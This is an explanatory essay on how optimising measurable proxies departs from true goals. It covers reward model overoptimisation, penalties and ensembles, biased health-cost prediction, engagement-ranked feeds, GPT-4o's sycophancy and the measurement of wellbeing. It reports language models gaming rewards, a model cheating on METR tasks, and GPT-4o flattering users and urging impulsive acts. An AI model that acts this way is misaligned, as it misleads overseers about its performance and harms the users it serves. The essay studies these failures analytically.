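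The size of the language model mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploit a proxy more, but the results may be compatible. Pan and colleagues also varied training time and control over actions, which affect how hard an agent can optimise the proxy, and Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model.

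KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning eventually reaches a higher peak gold score.

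Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the distance d in k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the score at the old peak from 1.4 to 3.2. This is an extrapolation from the formula, not an experimental result, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. New comparisons would reduce the losses from moving away from the reward model's training data, but not the random error already reflected in α.

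### Later tests of the curves

Some newer training methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, even though they have no explicit proxy to exploit. It treated GPT-4's verdicts on which answers were better as the truth. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The existence of the peak is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve. Correcting for answer length, an obvious candidate for the feature being exploited, did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

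Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question of how the peak depends on the amount of data. They imagine a large universe of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given question. If developers have M comparisons and a KL budget of K, then

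gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about the rest, so the best possible choice is the top answer among those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

If p is 0.01 and developers have 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is about 4.2 standard deviations, and any KL budget above 8.7 brings no further benefit. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling to only 4.7 and the useful budget to 11.

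Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score each proxy could achieve on 128 new questions, with 8,192 candidate answers per question.

| How the peak is assumed to grow with M | Share of variation explained (0.6-billion proxy, exact labels) |
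|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The formulas in the top two rows, which both imply steeply diminishing returns, fit almost equally well, although √(log M) fits the larger proxies better. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95%, and log M was very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

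Their model also helps explain overoptimisation. In their proof, the proxy reward for each answer is its expected gold reward given all the data. Expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are then always equal, so the gold score may level off but can't fall. A shortage of data therefore can't by itself explain the falls that Gao and colleagues observed. The reward model must also give unfamiliar answers higher scores than its data justify.

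### Staying where the proxy works

Laidlaw and colleagues build this idea into a definition. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy. If efficiency is measured from the base policy, reward hacking is any efficiency below zero. The definition excludes rewards that never related to the goal, and results that are disappointing but still better than the base policy.

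They then prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. Suppose W has a correlation of 0.8 with what people value across the welfare programmes that governments already run. A machine that raises W by 1.5 standard deviations with a χ² of 4 must raise true value by at least 0.375. If it needs a χ² of 9 for the same rise in W, the bound is −0.375, so people could end up worse off.

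This guarantee suggests two changes to the usual KL penalty. One is to replace KL divergence with χ², which penalizes rare, extreme departures much more heavily. The policy that exploited a heavy-tailed error in the earlier example had a KL divergence of only about 0.02 but a χ² of about a million.

The other change is to compare the situations the two policies lead to, not only the actions they take in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show why with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost identical to the base policy when compared action by action, but the small reductions add up and the patient's blood glucose leaves the healthy range. A penalty on "occupancy", meaning how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there, detects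 this drift.

They compared the penalties in five settings. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy reward leaves out their political cost. In the tomato grid, a robot should water plants but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The efficiencies below are calculated from their median results over five runs, with the base policy as the starting point and a policy trained on the true reward as the best attainable.

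| Environment | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −4,080% | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic | −180% | 1% | 11% |
| Blood glucose | −1,800% | −3% | 86% |
| Tomato grid | −131% | 18% | 124% |

The last figure is above 100% because the policy trained on the true reward didn't find the best solution. The fifth setting is a language model, where the penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. The true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a χ² penalty.

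In the pandemic row, the penalty prevented a disaster, but it also kept the machine so near the base policy that it missed nearly nine-tenths of the attainable improvement. The table somewhat overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the most true reward, which designers usually can't measure. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but it requires r, and estimating r takes at least some measurements of the true reward under the base policy.

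Gao and colleagues had found less benefit from penalties. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence and acted like early stopping, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. The two results are compatible, because a penalty that only stops the machine in time is still much better than no limit, which is the comparison in the table's first two columns.

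### Several reward models, and better teachers

Another safeguard is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Developers can average the scores, or use the lowest so that an answer has to score well on every model. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation. One of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

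Shared errors explain the limit. In the earlier example, a machine ranks programmes by a score whose errors vary as much as the true values, so its efficiency is 71%. The machine could instead average five such scores.

| Share of each score's error variance common to all five | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| none | 91% |
| half | 79% |
| nine-tenths | 72% |

Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, so adding more models of the same kind helps very little. If every model has learned that longer answers are better, they will all score a long bad answer too highly, and neither the average nor the lowest score will reveal the mistake.

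*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across the answers the language model actually writes, however accurately it ranks them. Accuracy tests usually count how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose reward model A ranks every pair of student essays correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51, while B gets a tenth of the pairs wrong and spreads its scores from 0 to 1. The learning signal from A is then roughly a hundred times weaker, so after a fixed amount of training B may have produced the better writer. A designer could fix this case by stretching A's scores, but the spread also depends on the learner. A strong writer could learn a lot, and a weak one almost nothing, from a reward model that distinguishes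 good essays from excellent ones but gives all others about the same low score. The paper's experiments confirm that a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

This result concerns how fast the learner raises its score. When a reward model's scores are widely spread, the learner reaches the peak sooner and, if training continues, also passes it sooner.

### Legal answers without a verdict

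The reward models in these experiments were trained to match the truth, but Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested a much cruder proxy in *Better Call Reward*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

The model gave an answer in the required form for 90% of questions before training and 11% afterwards. Sahoo and Shenk argue that not committing to an answer is an optimal response to any reward that counts surface features and doesn't penalise abstention. But they acknowledge that the verdict may simply have been cut off. The model had to put its verdict last, and its output was limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. During training, the average output grew to nearly 256 tokens.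 They can't tell which explanation is right without testing the model with a higher limit. They also trained only one model, once.

Accuracy did not rise at first in this experiment. It was 50%, 44% and 33% at three early checkpoints, measured on a smaller set of 84 questions, and the KL divergence at the third was only 0.007. Gao and colleagues' models were still improving at divergences hundreds of times larger. Accuracy probably failed to rise here because the proxy contained almost no information about which answers were correct. Before training, a similar score for how lawyerly an answer looked was, if anything, slightly lower for correct answers. Such a reward may not even qualify as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The experiment is therefore a warning about rewarding appearances, but only weak evidence about targets that are nearly right.

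Sahoo and Shenk designed the lawyerliness score to detect reward hacking. But it relied mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so after training nearly every output scored close to the maximum and the score no longer distinguished between them. Their citation check also failed. All 12 case names it found in the trained model's outputs had a plausible format, but that is no evidence that the cases exist or support the argument.

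The size of the collapse also depends on how one values a missing answer. Accuracy counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one, but a client might prefer no answer to bad advice. The table shows the result with one point for a correct answer, none for a missing one, and different penalties for a wrong one.

| Points for a wrong answer | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
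| 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| −2 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

Under the heaviest penalty, training on a worthless proxy appears to have helped, because a model that guesses at chance level does less harm when it gives no answer.

The same problem affects measurements of the most capable systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Measuring how well the model did requires first deciding whether passing a test by cheating counts as doing the task.

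### An artificial truth

In a controlled experiment, the true objective is also somebody's choice, and it can be wrong. In the sponge riddle, with 30,000 answers to choose from, the proxy selected one about a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model, which is the experiment's standard for a good answer, scored this at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

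Laidlaw and colleagues met the same difficulty in their language-model setting. They left out the comparison with a model trained on the true reward because they found that a model could hack that reward too, given enough optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold model and the proxies may also share some of the same errors, in which case their experiments would understate how far a real reward model departs from what people want.

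The tasks are also narrow, consisting of single answers to written prompts or simulators with a handful of variables. Experimenters can restart a simulation after a failure, such as gridlock in a simulated city. In the language-model experiments, the proxy usually stays fixed while the learner changes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that in practice models and their evaluators adapt to each other, and can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Gao and colleagues noted that their GPT-3-family models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

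The experiments are therefore better evidence for the general pattern of rise and fall than for any particular safe amount of optimisation. Even a precise curve would cover only part of the problem, because it measures the gap between a proxy and the labels that trained it. Gao and colleagues say their design does not address a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. This gap arises because people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, or approve of a robot hand that only appears to have grasped a ball. A chatbot trained on its users' approval is subject to both gaps.

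## Deployed systems that pursued a measurable stand-in

Investigators have no gold score for a deployed system, so they compare its proxy with a second measure they trust more, such as patients' diagnoses or what users say they want. That measure may also be wrong, so evidence from deployed systems is less exact than evidence from a simulator, but it concerns real people and targets that organisations actually chose.

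### Health-care costs in place of health

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to predict which patients will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually full access to one widely used product and could see its inputs, its predictions and the quantity it predicted.

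Health systems wanted to know how much care each patient would need, but the software they used predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The software did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital.

The software treated the two groups almost equally when judged by its own target, the cost of care. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Their diabetes, high blood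 pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. Better cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs themselves were unequal. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely reasons for the lower spending, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination.

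The software's errors correlated with patients' race, so the lost places were not spread across all patients, as they would have been if the errors were purely random. A designer who checked only its cost predictions would still have found almost nothing wrong.

To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working predictor could match the simulation exactly, because the simulation uses the number of conditions each patient turned out to have.

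The other method was to change the target. The researchers trained three new predictors in the same way on the same records: one for total costs, one for avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one for the number of chronic conditions active that year. Using records kept out of training, they then examined the top 3% of patients as ranked by each predictor.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
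|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients at the top of the ranking. The three predictors differed only in their target, so the choice of target must have caused the difference. Few studies of deployed systems can isolate that effect so clearly.

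We can also use the table to estimate the efficiency of predicting cost, supposing the true objective is to reach as many active chronic conditions as possible. A random 3% of patients would have about 3% of these conditions, the cost predictor's top 3% have 10.5%, and the top 3% from the best of the three predictors have 14.8%. The efficiency is therefore (10.5 − 3) / (14.8 − 3), or about 64% of the best predictor's improvement over random selection. This is much better than choosing at random, and a hospital that saw only this figure might reasonably have been satisfied, but an efficiency for the whole population doesn't show how the loss is distributed among patients.

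### Human review, and a new target

The hospital referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who saw additional information and considered whether to enrol them. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have produced 26.9%. The doctors could therefore have corrected much more of the error without changing how many people they took from each band. This suggests that human review may not make up for a poor target, although the result comes from one hospital, and administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

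Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop a better health measure for a later version. NIHCM, a health-care research foundation that funded the work, reports that the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health-care algorithms.

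The 84% describes only how the new scores rank patients. Showing that anyone's health improved would require following patients after the hospitals used the scores.

Even a perfect prediction of illness would be a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems want to give places to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But someone with six well-managed conditions may gain less than someone with two untreated ones. To measure benefit directly, a health system would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the programme, but past records contain at most one of those outcomes for each person.

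Even a hospital that cared only about money had a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the programmes don't reduce costs overall, because they mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care and increase spending on things like primary care. The researchers still accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since one purpose of the programmes is to save money and most of the industry did the same.

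### Feeds ranked by engagement

The hospital software made one prediction a year for each patient, whereas a social media company ranks posts many times a day and quickly learns which ones keep people on the platform. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by engagement gives users what they want only if they engage with the posts they want to see.

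Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption on 806 Twitter users in the United States over about two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

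The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement feed had more of the quantity.

| Quantity | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52% of the time. For ratings of anger in the text, it would be 63% of the time. Political content in the engagement feed was also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents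 after seeing it.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with its algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm therefore raised the proxy, time spent, while users' stated preferences rose only slightly overall and fell for political tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement feed to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings would bring them back. Readers did feel a little happier (by 0.12), but they also felt more of the other three emotions in the survey, including anger.

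The comparison rules out the explanation that people see angry tweets only because they choose to follow angry accounts. It doesn't isolate the effect of the engagement target as well as the hospital experiment isolated the effect of cost, because any other feature of Twitter's ranking system would also have affected the first feed.

### Asking people what they want

An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets each person rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

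Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides also did not differ significantly from those under the engagement feed.

The users who made these choices may have known exactly what they wanted. But if it also matters that citizens hear from people they disagree with, then changing the target replaced one error with another, because a feed that satisfies each user's stated preferences is a subset proxy, which covers only part of what matters.

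Milli and colleagues then tested a small change to how ties were broken. Each tweet had only three possible scores, so many tweets tied. Instead of breaking ties at random, they favoured tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced the hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. It did not lower the total score from users' own ratings, because each tweet was replaced by one with the same score.

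Some of these results may depend on the set-up. The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

The long-term effects could be larger or smaller than these. If the algorithm rewards anger, people may learn to write angrier tweets, which would make the chronological feed angrier too and hide part of the damage. But Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' general dislike of political opponents over periods of up to three months. That experiment varied only how the platforms ranked posts, so it could not detect changes in what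 people write.

A more recent experiment, described by Northwestern University (2026), followed people for two months, longer than the Twitter audit did. It compared three feeds: an engagement ranking modelled on those of major platforms, a chronological feed, and a redesigned ranking. The redesign gave less prominence to people who post extremely often and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to encourage constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The redesign reduced exposure to toxic content, as intended, without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. This suggests that a platform can give up some of what engagement ranking selects without making its users less satisfied.

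### A chatbot update that pleased too much

Chatbot companies can collect users' approval directly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users without good reason. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

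OpenAI wanted a model that was helpful and pleasant to use. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its existing training rewards. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal had some value, since a thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong.

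This resembles a trade-off proxy with too much weight on approval. As an invented example, suppose an answer's total reward is its main reward plus a weight w times the chance of a thumbs-up.

| Answer | Main reward | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if w = 0.4 | Total if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

The honest answer wins as long as w is below 0.5. Training that slightly favours one answer can gradually make that answer much more common, so a modest change in w may greatly change the model's behaviour.

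Several changes can also combine to cross a threshold that none of them crosses alone. The update included other changes, involving memory and fresher data. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have tipped the balance. In the invented example, the honest answer starts with a lead of 0.2. If each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08, the honest answer still wins after any one or two of them but loses after all three, so a company that tested each change separately would not detect the problem.

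OpenAI tested the whole update before releasing it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the offline evaluations did not detect the model's sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model seemed slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to some users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people. Those users liked it, which helped persuade the company to release it.

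The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training makes a model better at winning approval, users will approve of it more, whether or not its answers have improved. The lawyerliness score in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment failed for a similar reason. The testers' vague unease did not depend on user approval, and in this case it was the better evidence.

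It is unclear from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. The explanation comes from OpenAI, which presented it as an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, and outsiders can't retrain the model with and without the new reward. The explanation is plausible because it fits what controlled experiments have found about overoptimisation, but the episode is much weaker evidence than the comparison between hospital predictors.

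### What flattery does to people

*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots were more likely to return to them for later conversations, and ended up less satisfied with their social interactions in person.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, reports evidence that sycophantic answers can make people less aware of their own responsibility in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that sycophantic models made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the chatbot. It also cites Luettgau and colleagues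 (2025), who found that people readily take personal advice from AI assistants but that doing so doesn't improve their well-being.

These results pose a problem for the remedy OpenAI announced. Its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, includes a plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that please people for a minute and annoy them a day later. But if the company measured long-term satisfaction by whether people come back, the more sycophantic chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' study would still score better than the others after three weeks, so measuring over a longer period would not make up for using the wrong proxy.

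Anderson and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's own goals. They acknowledge that this is hard. Such outcomes appear days or weeks after a conversation, and the company rarely observes them. Even when it does, it is unclear which of many answers led to them. Approval is immediate and plentiful, so training tends to favour it.

The delay can hide losses at work too. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded their expertise. A hospital that looked only at the first few months would have judged the system a success. The loss also matters for safety, because specialists need that expertise to notice when the system is wrong.

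Flattery isn't the only influence on these outcomes, and Denton and colleagues explicitly avoid treating training on approval as the sole cause of the harms they describe. They also report that rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident in the real one, and that AI companions can improve the well-being of people who already have a moderate number of friends and contacts. Ibrahim and colleagues' published estimates mostly compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, so they are better evidence about how sycophantic a chatbot should be than about whether people would be better off without one.

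Users also disagree about what they want. Anderson and colleagues note that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. They propose that companies offer at least one optional mode, designed for long-term well-being, that lets users choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. This would give the system better information about what each person wants from a conversation. But a user who most needs a challenge may still choose an assistant that agrees, much as Milli and colleagues' participants chose not to hear from their opponents.

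### Which cases come to light

Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep large-scale algorithms secret, so outside researchers can seldom examine how they work. The known cases come disproportionately from systems that somebody was able to inspect, or that failed so visibly that the company had to explain what happened. Few people have a reason to write about a proxy that works well.

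Failures are more likely to be written about than successes, which can make failure look far more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 organisations each rely on a proxy, and 50 of the proxies fail badly. If researchers and journalists cover half of the failures but only about one in 200 of the proxies that work, readers will see 25 failures and about five successes. More than 80% of the published cases will be failures, compared with 5% of all cases. Some harms also go unreported. The racial gap in the hospital scores existed for some time before anyone outside had the data to find it, and patients who missed a place had no way of knowing why.

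Anderson and colleagues cite press accounts of users who developed delusions over days or weeks of conversation while the chatbot kept affirming them. Some of these users ended up in hospital or jail. The accounts are good evidence that this happens, but not of how often it happens or how many of these users would have become ill anyway.

Some simple proxies in published studies worked fairly well. One is the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. This is about the simplest rule a platform could use, but by users' stated preferences it was only 0.06 standard deviations behind Twitter's algorithm overall and 0.18 ahead for political tweets. It did so well partly because users had already done most of the filtering by choosing whom to follow.

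Another is avoidable cost. The next table shows the results for the three hospital predictors as efficiencies. As before, the starting point is a random 3% of patients, and the best attainable result is that of the best of the three predictors.

| Quantity predicted | Efficiency if total costs matter | Efficiency if avoidable costs matter | Efficiency if chronic conditions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
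| Total costs | 100% | 85% | 64% |
| Avoidable costs | 83% | 100% | 85% |
| Active chronic conditions | 67% | 82% | 100% |

A hospital unsure which of the three quantities mattered could predict avoidable costs and still get at least 83% of the best available result. This is the same kind of hedge as option Y in the welfare example, which was acceptable under both definitions of happiness. The drawback is that Black patients would make up 21.0% of the top 3%, compared with 26.7% when predicting chronic conditions.

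The proxy performs this well partly because the hospital uses it only to rank a fixed list of patients. The predictor can't cause or prevent emergency visits. If a hospital instead told a powerful machine to minimise avoidable costs, the machine could do so by keeping people healthy or by turning them away from the emergency department.

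## Measurement research on happiness and suffering

Happiness and suffering leave no records like the bills and diagnoses that the hospital predictors used. To put numbers into W = H − kS, researchers have to decide which question to ask people about how they are, and then ask it.

### Four candidates for H

One candidate is momentary feeling, or how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is from moment to moment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued for measuring this "experienced utility" directly. *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In experience sampling, a phone app beeps at random times and asks people what they are doing and how they feel. This largely avoids memory errors, but it is expensive and rarely captures uncommon events. In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day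 into episodes and report how they felt during each one. This costs less but relies on memory.

The best-known objection to judging a life only by how it feels comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Defenders of the view reply that few people who were already enjoying themselves in the machine would leave it for a real prison cell.

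A second candidate is life satisfaction. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10, and Gallup uses a ladder that runs from the worst possible life for the respondent to the best possible one. Economists such as Richard Layard favour life satisfaction as a goal for policy, partly because it lets people decide what counts. But the answers also reflect whatever people are thinking about at the time, so someone who has just had a raise may give money too much weight.

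Many economists prefer to define wellbeing as the satisfaction of desires. They infer what people want from their choices and call the result "decision utility". Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts that the word "utility" came to refer to preferences in the twentieth century, and that economists effectively stopped trying to measure or compare feelings until the 1970s. Choices are easy to observe, but people sometimes choose things they wish they didn't want. Anderson and colleagues mention smokers who enjoy smoking but despise the habit.

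The last candidate is a list of goods. Tyler VanderWeele's list, which Ruan and colleagues adopt as a starting point, has six: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. He treats the first five as valuable in themselves and financial security as a means to them. Researchers measure each with its own questions. A list is harder to satisfy with a euphoria drug than an objective of pleasant sensation alone, but combining the items into a single total requires getting the exchange rates between them right, as well as k.

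### The same lives, ranked differently

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) compared two of these candidates in more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. They measured life satisfaction with the ladder and feeling with yes-or-no questions about the previous day. "Positive affect" was the average of the answers on happiness, enjoyment, and frequent smiling or laughter, and "blue affect" was the average of those on worry and sadness.

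The table shows several differences between people as multiples of the difference that goes with roughly four times the income. A positive number means an improvement, so for blue affect it means less worry and sadness.

| Circumstance | Positive affect | Blue affect | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a headache | −4.45 | −3.41 | −0.78 |
| Spent the day alone | −7.13 | −2.10 | −0.75 |
| Has a college degree | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
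| Religion is important in daily life | 1.16 | −0.02 | 0.35 |

Suppose these differences were causal and a machine could either prevent a person's headaches or quadruple their income. It would prevent the headaches if its designers defined H as positive affect, and provide the money if they defined H as the ladder. A survey like this can't establish causes, and it asked about headaches and solitude on the same day as the emotions, which probably makes their effects on feeling look larger. But the two definitions differ by a factor of almost six on headaches, and they might still differ after any plausible correction for timing.

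### Income and happiness

The paper became famous for a different result. People with household incomes above $120,000 put themselves 0.23 of a rung higher on the ladder than people with $90,000 to $120,000, and the step up from the group below that was just as large. Positive affect hardly differed between the top two groups. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that more money keeps improving people's judgement of their lives but stops improving their feelings at about $75,000 a year. (That figure is just the middle of an income bracket running from $60,000 to $90,000.)

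In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth used experience sampling, collecting over a million answers from people who rated how they felt when asked on a continuous scale. Average feeling rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed to work out their disagreement with Barbara Mellers as a facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) traced much of it to the yes-or-no questions. At high incomes, people's positive affect averaged 89% of the maximum, so the questions could separate unhappy people from the rest but couldn't tell fairly happy people from very happy ones. The paper compares these questions to a dementia test, which can't rank healthy people by intelligence because nearly all of them pass.

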